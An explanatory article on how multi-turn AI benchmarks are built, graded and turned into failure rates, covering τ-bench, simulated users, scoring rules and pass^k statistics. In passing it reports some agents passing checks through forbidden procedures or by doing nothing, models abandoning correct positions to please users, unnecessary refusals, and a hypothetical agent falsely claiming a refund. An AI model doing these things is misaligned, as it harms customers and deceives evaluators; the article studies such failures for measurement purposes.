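# How benchmarks measure the failures of AI systems in multi-turn conversations with people

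## What does a benchmark of adaptive conversation consist of?

A conversation benchmark is a standard set of tasks for testing an AI system. On each task, researchers exchange several messages with the system and then judge the result. The system may be a plain language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, or an agent, a language model that can also operate software such as a booking database. Each message from either side is a turn, and one complete conversation on one task is a run.

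*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) introduced MT-Bench, an early benchmark of 80 multi-turn questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, mathematics and roleplay. Its creators wrote the user's messages by hand before any system had answered. In many newer benchmarks, the user's next message depends on what the system has just said. This brings the test closer to how people use these systems, but it also makes the results harder to interpret, because a recorded failure may come from the system, the user's side or the grading.

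### One task and its parts

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents as customer-service staff for a mock airline with 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The following example uses the airline's rules but an invented customer. Last night she bought a basic economy ticket from New York to Seattle for 20 May, and she now wants to fly on 22 May instead.

The task starts as a written instruction for whoever plays the customer. It gives her goal and some facts that she keeps to herself until they matter: she cannot leave before 11 in the morning, she will not pay for a better cabin, and she will accept a cancellation and a new booking if the agent proposes one. One real τ-bench instruction describes a customer who "will not say anything that is not asked". The benchmark's successor, *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), splits such instructions into what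 the customer knows, what she does not know, and what she should do if the agent says a particular thing.

The agent sees a policy document and a set of tools, but not this instruction. The policy forbids changing the flights on a basic economy ticket, but it lets a customer cancel any reservation within 24 hours of booking. It also requires the agent to list the details of any change and get an explicit "yes" before making it. The tools search for flights and look up, book, change and cancel reservations. They do not enforce the fare rules, so if the agent tries to change the flight on a basic economy ticket, the change will go through.

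A good run goes roughly like this. The customer asks to move her flight. The system asks for her user ID and reservation number, looks up the ticket, explains that the fare doesn't allow changes, and says she can still cancel and book again. She agrees and only now mentions the 11 o'clock limit. The system searches, reads back a flight and a price, waits for her to confirm, then cancels the old reservation and books the new one.

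A benchmark needs rules for when to end a run. In τ-bench, the customer's side ends it by sending a stop signal, and Yao and colleagues also cut off any run at 30 agent actions, counting both tool calls and messages. Barres and colleagues added one signal for when the agent has transferred the customer to a human colleague, and another for when the customer's instruction contains too little information to continue. These rules can affect the result, because a run may end before a system that would have recovered a couple of turns later can do so. In *VERA-MH* (2026), a benchmark of mental health chatbots, the simulated users end the conversation when they expect nothing more of use from the chatbot, and many conversations end in apparent frustration.

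The remaining part is the grader, the rule, model or person that decides whether the run failed. For the flight change, a rule is enough. An end-state check compares the final contents of the database with the expected contents, here a cancelled reservation for 20 May and a new one for 22 May. This works only if the task has a single correct final state, which takes some care to arrange. The airline's rules, read literally, would also let the customer upgrade to an economy ticket, which can be changed, and then change the flight, so her instruction rules out paying for a better cabin. To find and remove such ambiguities, Yao and colleagues ran each draft task with an agent, read the transcript and tightened the instruction. They ran every task in their retail domain more than 40 times. Later benchmarks have the same parts. For example, *T1-Bench* (2026) pairs a simulated customer who has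 a goal with an agent that has tools and policies.

### What "adaptive" means

Two other systems given the same task can end up, within a few messages, in conversations that differ from the first and from each other. One tells the customer that the fare allows no changes and offers no alternative. Her instruction covers an offer to cancel and rebook, but the system hasn't made one, so she asks whether anything else is possible, or gives up. The other system asks what time suits her, and when she mentions the 11 o'clock limit, it changes the flight. She thanks it and leaves content, but the run fails the end-state check because the policy forbade the change.

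This is the sense of "adaptive" here: the system's reply changes the next user message. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) sets the loop out formally. In slightly simplified notation, let $u_t$ be the user's message at step $t$, $v_t$ the system's reply, and $H_t$ the history of both up to that point. Then

$$u_t \sim U(\cdot \mid s, H_{t-1}), \qquad v_t \sim a(\cdot \mid H_{t-1}, u_t),$$

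where $U$ is the user side, $a$ is the system under test and $s$ is the scenario, with its goal and its withheld facts. The sign $\sim$ means that each message is a random draw, so the same history can lead to different next messages. The scenario $s$ enters only the user's half, and the system has to find out what it contains by asking. And because $H_{t-1}$ includes the system's own earlier replies, an early mistake feeds into everything that either side writes afterwards.

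The scenario and the rules stay the same for every system, but the messages vary, so comparing two systems at their fourth reply means comparing them in different situations. The simulated customer may also behave differently when a single system repeats a task. Yao and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is, to 0 for the agent and 1 for the simulated customer, so much of the variation between their runs starts with the customer.

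A test made of single questions cannot show failures of this kind. If one prompt contains every fact about the flight, the system only has to apply a rule. It has no opportunity to forget to ask about the departure time, act before the customer has agreed, or keep relying on a wrong assumption from an earlier reply. These problems are typical of longer conversations. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) observed that models guess at missing details, offer a complete solution too early and then rely on it too heavily. Single-question tests also leave out the user's behaviour. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) points out that an exam benchmark gives the model the whole question, often with the possible answers, whereas people rephrase, leave things out and rely on what they said before. *TurnWise* (2026) therefore treats multi-turn ability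 as a separate dimension, and isolates it by comparing a model's replies in a conversation with its replies to an equivalent single prompt.

### Who plays the user

Benchmarks fill the user's seat in five main ways. The table lists them from the least adaptive to the most.

| User side | What the researchers settle in advance | What the system's replies can change |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed history | Every message except the system's last reply | Nothing before the grading |
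| Replay | Every user message | Only the system's own half of the history |
| Scripted release | The facts, and how fast they come out | At most the order and wording of the facts |
| Simulated user | A goal, facts and instructions for a language model | What the user says, and when the run ends |
| Live person | A task to carry out | Anything the person thinks, says or does |

*MultiChallenge* (Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) contains 273 fixed conversation histories of at most ten turns. Each ends with a user message, and the system writes only the reply to that message. In one, a user looking for a restaurant mentions in passing that his girlfriend has a nut allergy, and later asks for dessert recipes. The conversations test whether a system recalls such details about the user, keeps to an instruction from the first turn, edits the right version of a text, and stays consistent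 with what the assistant said earlier. A language model grades each reply by answering one yes-or-no question, such as whether any of the recipes contains nuts. Model graders agreed with experienced human raters 93% of the time when they answered such a question, and 36% of the time when they received the whole conversation and judged freely.

These fixed texts began as adaptive conversations. One model planned the exchange, another played a user trying to make the assistant fail, and a model drawn at random from six leading ones played the assistant. The planner stopped once it detected a failure. Human editors then reworked the text and kept an example only if at least three of the six models failed on it. Scale AI, which made the benchmark, warns on its *MultiChallenge* page that this selection biases the test against those six models. A test with fixed texts can still change. In February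 2026, Scale AI switched to a new grading model and revised the questions, improving the grader's accuracy on 54 tasks.

A fixed history gives every system exactly the same words and requires only one reply per task. But the earlier replies came from another model, so a system may have to stand by statements it never made, and the test cannot show whether it would have reached that situation by itself. The style of the history can also affect the results. In *Beyond Borrowed Histories* (2026), a study of role-play, rewriting the same events in duller prose reversed the ranking of two models.

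In replay, the system writes new replies, but the user's messages come from an earlier run and stay the same whatever the system answers. *TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes a replay condition as a comparison for its own reactive benchmark. Replay needs no user model and reproduces the user's side exactly, but problems start as soon as a new reply departs from the old one. If the recorded customer agrees to cancel and rebook, but the system under test has not suggested this, her message at best makes no sense and at worst gives away the solution.

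*Tokengeist* (2026), a study of which earlier turns a model's output depends on, illustrates how much correction replay can need. Its researchers drew four candidate replies at a time and kept the one closest to the recorded reply. In 16 to 20% of assistant turns, they had to tell the model which type of turn to produce, typically because it had called a tool where the recorded assistant had asked the user a question. That is acceptable in a study of attribution, but in a benchmark it would help the system pass the test. Replay fits best where researchers want to hold the user constant, as in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026), which examines how much of a model's later behaviour comes from its own earlier replies.

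Under scripted release, the simulated user reveals the facts in stages. Laban and colleagues took complete questions from existing tests and cut them into pieces. In one, the opening message asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. Later messages add that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that 2 melt every 15 minutes and that he wants 60. A small language model picks the piece that fits best at each point and rephrases it, revealing at most one per turn, and the run ends when the system answers correctly or the pieces run out. Every system can receive the same information either in stages or all at once, which allows a clean comparison between the two. Chen and colleagues class this benchmark as not reactive, which is a little strict because the choice of the next piece can depend on the system's reply, although the content of the pieces cannot. A customer limited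 to such a script could not accept or decline the offer to rebook. Laban and colleagues call their simulation simplistic and idealized, because the user never derails the conversation and always supplies enough information to solve the task.

A simulated user can do all of these things. In τ-bench, a language model receives the customer's instruction and the conversation so far, without the agent's tool calls, and writes the customer's next message. Yao and colleagues put the cost in 2024 at 23 cents per retail task for the simulated customer and 38 cents for the agent, so researchers can repeat a task many times. But the simulated user adds a second source of error. Chen and colleagues found that a model left to improvise could drift away from the scenario or reveal facts at the wrong time. They therefore use one model call to interpret the system's reply, fixed rules to decide what the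 user does next (such as correcting the system or supplying a missing fact), and another model call to put that into words. Barres and colleagues instead constrain the user through its environment. In their telecom tasks, the simulated customer has a mock phone, and when the agent asks about airplane mode, the answer comes from the phone's actual state.

Making simulated users realistic is harder. Early simulated users in *VERA-MH* wrote several paragraphs in flawless grammar and thanked the chatbot profusely. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with people and found the simulators too cooperative and too similar to one another. Chen and colleagues found that changing who or what plays the user can turn a pass into a failure on the same task.

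The remaining option is to use live people. Chang and colleagues recruited 650 paid participants for the main ChatBench study and gave them questions from MMLU, a widely used collection of multiple-choice exam questions. Participants had to consult a chatbot on nine of the questions, in whatever way they liked, and received $5 plus 10 cents for each correct answer. If all of the base pay is counted toward those nine conversations, each cost about 56 cents, more than twice the 23 cents for a simulated customer in τ-bench. Recruiting and checking participants, and doing so again for every new system, probably costs more than the payments themselves. Tests with live people are also harder to repeat, because a person who has the same conversation again will remember the first one.

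Using people does not make a test fully realistic either. ChatBench's participants worked on exam questions that the researchers had chosen. Zhou and colleagues had 451 people play the customer in τ-bench and kept the agent and the tasks the same, which isolates the effect of the user. But those people were also following written instructions and had no real flight at stake.

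## What counts as a failure, and how does that differ between tasks?

Benchmarks use at least eight different rules to decide whether a run failed, and the same transcript can fail under one rule and pass under another.

In an invented conversation, a customer asks an online shop's AI system to return two items that cost $38.20 and $23.30. The system replies ten times, and each reply counts as a turn. In turn four, it adds up the prices wrongly and promises her $71.50. She questions the sum, and the system corrects it to $61.50 in turn seven. She agrees, the system files the return in turn eight, and its last reply repeats the amount. The final state of the database is correct, but the customer is still dissatisfied because she had to find the mistake herself, and she rates the conversation two out of five.

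### Results

Yao and colleagues grade each run of τ-bench with a product of two conditions:

$$r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}}, \qquad r \in \{0, 1\}.$$

Here $r_{\text{action}}$ is 1 if the final database is identical to the single correct outcome, and $r_{\text{output}}$ is 1 if the agent's messages contain all the information the task requires. In one retail task, a customer asks to return a water bottle and exchange two other items. If only one of these is possible, she wants to know what each would save her. The agent passes if the return is its only change to the database and its messages contain both the strings "54.04" and "41.64".

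The refund conversation passes both checks because the database is right and "61.50" appears in turn seven. The rule requires only that certain text appear, so also stating a wrong amount does not make the run fail. The run would pass even if the system had said $61.50 in turn four and $71.50 in turn seven, which would leave the customer with the wrong figure.

Barres and colleagues extended the list to five criteria in τ²-Bench, and each task uses some of them. Besides the database and the required information, a task can specify conditions on the final state (e.g. the phone has a connection), statements that must be true of the conversation (e.g. the agent diagnosed the cause), or a list of expected actions. The telecom tasks use only the conditions on the final state, so the agent can get the phone working in any way.

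Different implementations of the same benchmark can use different scoring rules. Inspect Evals' *Tau2*, a separate implementation of τ²-Bench, describes a telecom rule that requires both correct tool calls and the right end state. Its airline rule combines correct tool calls with goals that a language model grades. According to *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), however, the airline score depends on the final database and the required facts. Comparing two published scores therefore requires checking which version of the rule produced each one.

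### Procedures

Yao and colleagues concede that an agent can pass under their scoring rule by reaching the right result in a forbidden way. For example, it might file a return without the customer's explicit confirmation, which the shop's policy requires.

Banerjee, Lan and Cao (2026), in *CRM-Agent-Bench*, try to close this gap. Their benchmark has 555 tasks in customer relationship management, the software with which companies keep track of customers and orders. Each task declares its own set of checks $D$, which can cover the agent's actions, their arguments and order, the content of its replies, the final records and anything it must not do. The run succeeds if every declared check $c$ equals 1:

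$$Y = \prod_{c \in D} c(\tau, x_T),$$

where $\tau$ is the complete record of the run and $x_T$ is the final state. A forbidden action fails the run even if the tool rejects the attempt and no record changes. The refund conversation would pass unless its task declared a check on the amounts that the system quotes.

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, apply such checks to everything the agent says as well as to what it does. One condition, data faithfulness, requires the data in each of the agent's messages to match what its tools have returned so far. No tool returned $71.50, so the refund conversation fails at turn four, and no later correction can change that. The errors they found in the model Mistral-Large-3 included wrong refund calculations.

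Cao and colleagues regraded τ-bench runs by three models from 2025. Depending on the model and domain, between 27% and 78% of the runs that had passed broke at least one of six conditions. Four of the conditions concern procedure, and the other two require the agent to respect the customer's wishes and answer their questions.

Such figures depend heavily on which rules the researchers check. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined 58 runs with a perfect τ²-Bench score and found at least one procedural violation in 48 of them, or 83%. *Formal Policy Enforcement* checked 1,368 retail runs for agents that opened product information before identifying the customer. This happened in 17 runs, 13 of which received full marks. The papers examined different sets of runs, so these results do not contradict each other, but a reported policy violation means little unless the reader knows which part of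 the policy was broken.

### Replies and users

When there is no database to inspect, the grader must judge the text. In TurnFlow, Chen and colleagues grade the last reply against elements that it must contain and elements that it must not. In one scenario, the owner of a small bakery with two part-time employees gradually adds daily 6 a.m. deliveries, catering, a staffed counter in a coffee shop and subscription boxes to her plans, then asks for a rollout schedule. The reply must make clear that all this is more than the bakery can do, and it must not treat the full plan as feasible. A language model extracts the evidence from the reply, and fixed code applies the scenario's rule, which may require all elements, a minimum number or one of several alternatives. Some forbidden elements fail the reply regardless of what else it contains. The refund conversation would pass such a test because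 its last reply gives the right amount. If the system had ended with only "you're welcome", the same rule would have recorded a missing element.

To detect that a system has abandoned a correct position, a benchmark must compare at least two replies, one in which the system is right and a later one in which it gives way. Chen and colleagues observed this pattern in their transcripts, where models at first recognized that a project exceeded the user's capacity and then went along with each new demand. TurnFlow marks the final plan as a failure, but its verdict does not show whether the system was ever right. Tests in which the user pushes back do record this, and some also record the turn at which the system gives way. A rule that counted every change of answer as a failure would also penalize corrections, such as the one in the refund conversation, where the system moves from a wrong answer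 to a right one.

Harmful output should be checked for in every turn. One harmful reply fails the run, even if the system apologizes in the next turn, just as a forbidden action in CRM-Agent-Bench fails a run that ends well. This rule makes sense for output such as instructions for a weapon, which the user keeps whatever the system writes afterwards. It would not normally apply to a wrong refund amount.

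The remaining two rules are about the user. *MonitrLLM* (Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues, 2026) collected ChatGPT conversations from students, each with a note on how it had gone and a rating from one to five. It counted a failure only if the note or the rating indicated that the student had not reached the goal, and never inferred one from the transcript alone. A rating alone can mislead. One student gave a long conversation four out of five but noted that about 10% of the content was inaccurate. The refund customer's conversation would probably count as a failure because she rated it two out of five, even though she got her money.

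A benchmark can also grade what the user believes or decides at the end. ChatBench, the study with exam questions by Chang and colleagues, grades the answer that the participant picks after consulting the chatbot. This score includes the participant's own contribution, because they may misread a correct explanation or catch the chatbot's mistake. The refund customer caught the mistake and knew the right amount when she agreed to the return, so her conversation does not count as a failure under this rule.

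The table compares the rules.

| What counts as failure | Where the grader looks | How conditions combine | Who judges | Does recovery cancel an earlier error? | Refund conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong end state | Final database | All must hold | Code | Yes | Pass |
| Required information missing | All replies together | All must hold | Code that matches text | Yes | Pass |
| Policy or procedure broken | Every turn | All must hold | Code, a language model or both | No | Fail, if the rules cover statements |
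| Required element missing or forbidden element present | Last reply | All, a threshold, alternatives or a veto | A language model and code | Yes | Pass |
| Correct position abandoned | An earlier and a later reply | One change for the worse is enough | Usually a language model | Depends on whether the test goes on after the change | Pass |
| Harmful output | Every reply | One is enough | A language model or a person | No | Pass |
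| User reports failure | The user's note and rating | Either is enough | The user, with researchers reading the report | If the user thinks so | Fail |
| User ends with a wrong answer or decision | The user's final choice | One condition | An answer key | Yes | Pass |

The choice of judge is partly independent of the other choices. In *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward*, for example, Chuang, Kulkarni and colleagues still grade the final state but use a language model in place of the database. This makes new tasks easier to build, but it adds another model that can make mistakes.

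### Hard cases

Sometimes the agent should refuse a customer's request. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), a paper on the quality of conversational benchmarks, gives the example of an airline that lets customers change passengers' details but not the number of passengers. If a customer asks to remove a passenger, the final database should be unchanged. But an agent that misunderstood the request or did nothing also leaves the database unchanged.

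Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in another paper called *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, found a pass of this kind in τ²-Bench. A customer wanted to return two orders, and the agent transferred the conversation to a human colleague without filing anything. The run passed because the agent left the database unchanged, which matched the expected final state, but human reviewers judged it a failure.

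A benchmark can reduce this problem by requiring the agent to explain the refusal and by including similar requests that the policy allows, which a system that refuses everything will fail. Chen and colleagues do something similar across their categories. Some scenarios require the system to stop the user, while most of the others require it to finish the task, so a system can fail by refusing unnecessarily.

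An agent can avoid every violation and still fail the task. On the 165 CRM-Agent-Bench tasks that prohibit something, the agents avoided every prohibited action or change in 91.2% of runs but met all the requirements in only 66.8%. Banerjee and colleagues also warn that a run without violations does not necessarily show good judgment, because the agent may have turned the action down, done nothing, or never had access to the tool.

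τ-bench gives no partial credit, so an agent that corrects the address on one order but forgets the others gets zero. Yao and colleagues examined 36 failures of GPT-4o in 2024 and found that 19% were incomplete solutions to requests with several parts. Partial credit would separate these from runs in which the agent achieved nothing.

However, a partly finished task is sometimes worse than one the agent never started. The shop in τ-bench allows only one exchange per order, so an agent that exchanges the first of two items straight away can no longer exchange the second. Giving the agent half marks would count this mistake as progress. Partial credit is safest when the parts are independent and someone can finish the rest later.

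Any rule that compares the result with a single expected outcome can count a valid alternative solution as a failure. Although Yao and colleagues wrote their instructions carefully, Cao and colleagues found τ-bench tasks that left out legitimate alternatives. In some, a written criterion accepted the alternative while the database check rejected it. Conditions on the final state, as in the telecom tasks, allow more solutions because they specify only what matters to the customer. Chen and colleagues allow groups of alternative elements. They had people review 100 scenarios, asking among other things whether the criteria left room for reasonable alternatives, and the reviewers accepted the criteria in 89%.

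When a user gives up before a task is finished, it is not obvious whether the user or the agent is at fault. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, had people play the customer in τ-bench's retail tasks. Participants clicked a button to end each conversation, and the researchers then applied τ-bench's original rule to the database as it stood. If a participant lost patience and quit one message before the agent filed the return, the conversation would count as a failure, just as if the agent had filed the wrong return.

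Runs that the user abandons should probably count as failures when the goal was achievable, because bad conversations often end with the user giving up. One of the students in Ojewale and colleagues' study stopped a long coding session because going on felt like too much work. Excluding these runs would remove some of the worst conversations from the results. But the benchmark should record who ended the run and when. If the right answer to a customer was "no", she may have left because she accepted it.

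Simulated users can also end a conversation too early for technical reasons. Cao and colleagues found runs in which the simulated customer confirmed an action and sent the stop signal in the same message, so the agent never got to act. Some of these runs passed by accident.

When a run hits the turn limit, the verdict can depend on where the limit falls. The refund conversation would pass the end-state check if it stopped after turn eight, but fail if it stopped after turn six, when the customer would still believe the $71.50 figure.

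Banerjee and colleagues stop a run after 30 turns or 1,200 seconds. They exclude runs that failed because of the infrastructure, but they count a run as a failure if a person confirms that the agent was making no progress when time ran out. How researchers treat runs that hit the limit can change the failure rate a great deal. If 60 of 100 runs pass, 20 fail and 20 hit the limit, the failure rate per run is 40% when researchers count the cut-off runs as failures and 25% when they drop them.

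A generous message limit makes the problem smaller. Inspect Evals tested GPT-5 on τ²-Bench without a limit, while the official leaderboard allows 100 messages. On telecom tasks, the success rate was 93.9% without the limit and 95.8% on the leaderboard. On airline tasks, it was 58.0% and 62.5%. The airline result has a standard error of about seven points, so these differences are not evidence that the limit mattered much, although the two set-ups also differed in the number of attempts per task.

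### One verdict or several

A single pass/fail verdict is defensible when meeting the other conditions can't make up for failing one. In one CRM-Agent-Bench run, the agent charged a customer twice for a $15.50 purchase. The checks on its reply, its actions and their order all passed. Only the check on the final state revealed the error, because the customer had 310 loyalty points instead of 155. Averaging the four checks would give this run 75%, which is far too high for a double charge. A strict verdict also suits companies deciding whether they can let an agent handle a type of request alone, as many must. It also gives developers less room to advertise only the measure that makes their system look best.

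The case for a strict verdict weakens as the list of conditions grows. If a grader wrongly reports a violation 2% of the time on each of six checks, and these errors are independent, about 11% of faultless runs will fail. A strict verdict also gives every violation the same weight. Cao and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own rule, which disqualifies a run for a misquoted price that the agent corrects a moment later, just as it does for an unauthorized payment. They suggest weighting violations by risk, though someone would have to set the weights.

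Separate measures avoid some of this and show what went wrong. Vaghasiya and colleagues propose to replace the single verdict with three:

$$\mathbf{c} = (C_{\text{tool}},\ C_{\text{task}},\ C_{\text{outcome}}).$$

They stand for whether the agent used its tools correctly, whether it completed the task, and whether a check of the outcome confirms that it did. This would distinguish an agent that calls the right tool but stops halfway from one that calls the wrong tool. An agent that claims to have issued a refund but hasn't would fail the outcome check.

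Reporting results separately can also change which system looks better. In Cao and colleagues' retail runs, Mistral-Large-3 completed 68% of tasks and Kimi-K2-Thinking completed 61%. With all six conditions added, Mistral-Large-3's rate fell to 16% and Kimi-K2-Thinking's fell to 27%. A company that can check every message before it goes out might still reasonably prefer Mistral-Large-3, but it needs both pairs of numbers to decide.

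Scoring a conversation on separate measures helps only if one of them covers the problem. The refund conversation would probably pass all three of Vaghasiya and colleagues' measures, since the tool call, the task and the outcome were all in order. Catching the wrong quote and the customer's annoyance would require separate measures. Sierra's *Benchmarking agents in collaborative real world scenarios*, which presents the company's τ²-Bench benchmark, leaves scores that reward more than completing the task to future work.

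Tool-Veritas, a benchmark that Vaghasiya and colleagues built alongside their proposal, has a feature that is more useful for the refund case. When a tool call fails, the agent may read the error message and try again, and the benchmark records success at the first attempt separately from success after a repair. A benchmark could do the same for statements. The refund run would then count as a completed task with one false statement, which the system repaired after the customer objected. A developer would learn more from that than from a pass or a fail, and could distinguish this system from one that notices its own mistake.

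Whether a correction should cancel an error depends on what happened between the two. If the system had filed the return in turn five, the customer would have agreed to it based on a false amount, and the correction in turn seven would have come too late, even though the final database would be the same. A strict veto therefore makes most sense for errors that a later turn cannot undo, such as disclosing a customer's address to a stranger. Errors that the system corrects before anyone relies on them can be counted separately. Someone still has to decide which errors belong in which group for each task.

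## How do graded conversations become a failure rate?

After a grader marks every run as a pass or a fail, researchers still have to decide what to count. That decision can change which of two systems looks better, even if everyone accepts the grades.

### Four rates from the same verdicts

Suppose four people test two customer-service systems, X and Y. Each person uses each system once to return an item (task A) and once to change a flight (task B), which gives eight runs per system.

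| | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Dev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, task A | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| X, task B | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| Y, task A | fail | pass | pass | pass |
| Y, task B | fail | pass | pass | pass |

Every run contains ten replies from the system. X gives one faulty reply in each of its failed runs, Y gives three in each, and the other runs have none. This produces four different failure rates:

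| Unit | What counts as a failed unit | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn | A faulty reply | 2 of 80 (2.5%) | 6 of 80 (7.5%) |
| Run | A failed run | 2 of 8 (25%) | 2 of 8 (25%) |
| Task | A task with at least one failed run | 1 of 2 (50%) | 2 of 2 (100%) |
| User | A person with at least one failed run | 2 of 4 (50%) | 1 of 4 (25%) |

X has the lower failure rate per turn and per task, Y has the lower rate per user, and the two tie per run. All four rates are legitimate. A company that wants to know how many conversations its staff will have to repair needs the rate per run. If one bad experience is enough to lose a customer, the rate per user matters more.

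Any rate based on "at least one" failure grows with the number of opportunities to fail. If each conversation has an independent 2% chance of failing, a person who has 50 conversations has a 64% chance of at least one failure. The same effect appears in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, which took 237 conversations that had gone badly and replaced one earlier reply at a time, with about six replacements per conversation. At least one replacement improved the result in 63.7% of the conversations, although most individual replacements changed nothing.

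### Repeated runs of the same task

A rate per task has this problem too, because every extra run is another chance for the task to fail. Yao and colleagues avoided it in τ-bench by fixing the number of runs at $k$. Their measure, pass^k ("pass hat k"), is the probability that a system succeeds in all $k$ runs of the same task, averaged over tasks. The older measure pass@k, which comes from code generation, is the probability that at least one of $k$ runs succeeds.

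Let $p_i$ be the probability that the system succeeds in a single run of task $i$, and let $M$ be the number of tasks. If the runs of a task are independent, all $k$ succeed with probability $p_i^k$ and all $k$ fail with probability $(1-p_i)^k$. Therefore

$$\text{pass\^{}k} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i^k, \qquad \text{pass@k} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right].$$

Nobody knows $p_i$, so researchers run each task $n$ times and count the successes $c$. There are $\binom{n}{k}$ ways to pick $k$ of the $n$ runs. In $\binom{c}{k}$ of these sets every run is a success, and in $\binom{n-c}{k}$ every run is a failure. The estimates for one task are therefore

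$$\frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}} \quad \text{for pass\^{}k}, \qquad 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}} \quad \text{for pass@k},$$

and the benchmark's score is their average over tasks. Both estimates are unbiased, meaning that they would be right on average if researchers repeated the whole experiment many times. This is because each set of $k$ runs is itself a fair sample of $k$ independent runs.

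System X succeeded in four of four runs on task A and two of four on task B. For task B and $k=2$, one of the six possible pairs of runs contains two successes and five contain at least one, so pass^2 is 1/6 and pass@2 is 5/6. Both are 1 on task A, so the averages across the two tasks are 0.58 for pass^2 and 0.92 for pass@2. System Y succeeded in three of four runs on each task.

| $k$ | pass^k, X | pass^k, Y | pass@k, X | pass@k, Y |
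|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

At $k=1$, pass^k and pass@k both equal the success rate per run. At $k=2$, X scores higher on pass^k and Y scores higher on pass@k. X fails on only one task, so it looks dependable on the other. Y sometimes fails on both tasks, but a second attempt always succeeds when the first fails. Retries are useful in programming, where tests can identify the attempt that works, but a customer whose flight the agent has wrongly cancelled can't choose the best of four conversations.

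Reporting both measures can show how a system has improved. In *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, Milletarì and Kundu (2026) compared a language model before and after extra training on business tasks. Its success rate in single runs rose clearly, but the difference in pass@5 was not statistically significant, and the two versions scored almost the same on pass@20. The training seems mainly to have made the model more reliable on tasks it could already sometimes do.

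One of several mistakes researchers can make with these formulas is to average over tasks before taking the power. This gives $0.75^4 = 0.32$ for both X and Y, which hides the difference between them. That figure is the probability that four customers with randomly chosen tasks all succeed. In *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026), the fourth power of the best single-run rate would be about 0.4%, whereas the highest pass^4 was 13.40%. The gap arises because some tasks were far easier than others.

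Another is to estimate pass^k for each task as $(c/n)^k$, which Milletarì and Kundu show is too high on average. For example, if a task's true success probability is 0.5, its true pass^4 is 0.06, but the estimate from four runs averages 0.17. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which presents a benchmark of 507 business tasks with 20 runs each, gives both this shortcut and the unbiased formula, so a reader needs to know which one produced a score.

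The unbiased estimate, however, becomes very noisy when $k$ is close to $n$. *AgentWorld* (2026), a framework for testing agents, gives the example of an agent that succeeds in eight of ten runs and has an estimated pass^8 of 2.2%. With nine successes the estimate would be 20%, and with ten it would be 100%. Raising 0.8 to the eighth power instead gives 17%. The data are therefore compatible with very different levels of reliability, and the 2.2% is not a precise forecast. Similarly, Y's pass^4 of zero doesn't show that four successes in a row are impossible.

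Finally, $n$ must count independent runs. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) describes an evaluation formula in which $n$ was mistakenly set to the number of tests run on one program. A program that passed four of ten tests received a pass@5 of 0.98, and one that passed two of five received 1.00, although each was a single attempt that failed most of its tests. Treating ten replies in one conversation as ten runs would be the same mistake.

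### Risk per turn

To connect a rate per turn with a rate per run, suppose that the first faulty reply fails the run and that each turn carries the same risk $h$, whatever came before. The system gets through one turn with probability $1-h$ and through $T$ turns with probability $(1-h)^T$. The chance of at least one failure is

$$1-(1-h)^T.$$

A system with a 2% risk of failure per turn has about an 18% chance of failing at least once in ten turns and a 64% chance in fifty. A benchmark with long conversations can therefore produce a much higher failure rate per run than one with short conversations, even if the system is equally reliable in each turn.

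Conversations usually break the formula's assumptions. For example, errors come in clusters because one mistake can lead to others. Y's replies were faulty 7.5% of the time, which would imply that 54% of its ten-turn runs fail, but only 25% did. The $h$ in the formula is the risk of a first failure among conversations that have had none so far, not the share of all replies that are faulty.

Second, conversations differ in difficulty. Suppose half of them have a 1% risk of failing at each turn and the other half have a 20% risk. In the first turn, the average risk is 10.5%. By the eleventh, most of the difficult conversations have failed, and the average risk among the conversations that remain is 3.0%. The measured risk falls even though the risk per turn within each conversation stays constant.

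*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) found a similar steep decline in the risk of failure per step. It ran an AI version of the marshmallow test, in which an agent could take a small reward at any of 20 steps or wait for a larger one. Taking the small reward counted as a failure. At the first step, 6.2% of runs failed. If that risk had stayed constant, 72% would have failed by the last step, but only 17.6% did. These figures pool eight families of mostly older models and 64 experimental conditions, so some of the decline probably arises because the runs most prone to failure failed early, leaving the less prone ones.

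A similar dispute concerns longer tasks that agents do without a user. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposed that agents face a constant risk of failure for every minute a person would need for the task, so that doubling a task's length squares the probability of success. The data came from METR, a research organization that tests AI agents. *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (Ord, February 2026) withdrew the hypothesis after a new analysis by Gus Hamilton found that the risk declined during a task for every model.

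But *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proved that success rates at different task lengths cannot settle the question, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with constant risk, can produce the same curve. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to the first paper. Repeated runs provide some of the missing information, because runs of the same task will tend to agree if tasks of the same length differ a lot in difficulty. Zhao reports that 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data were unanimous, compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent.

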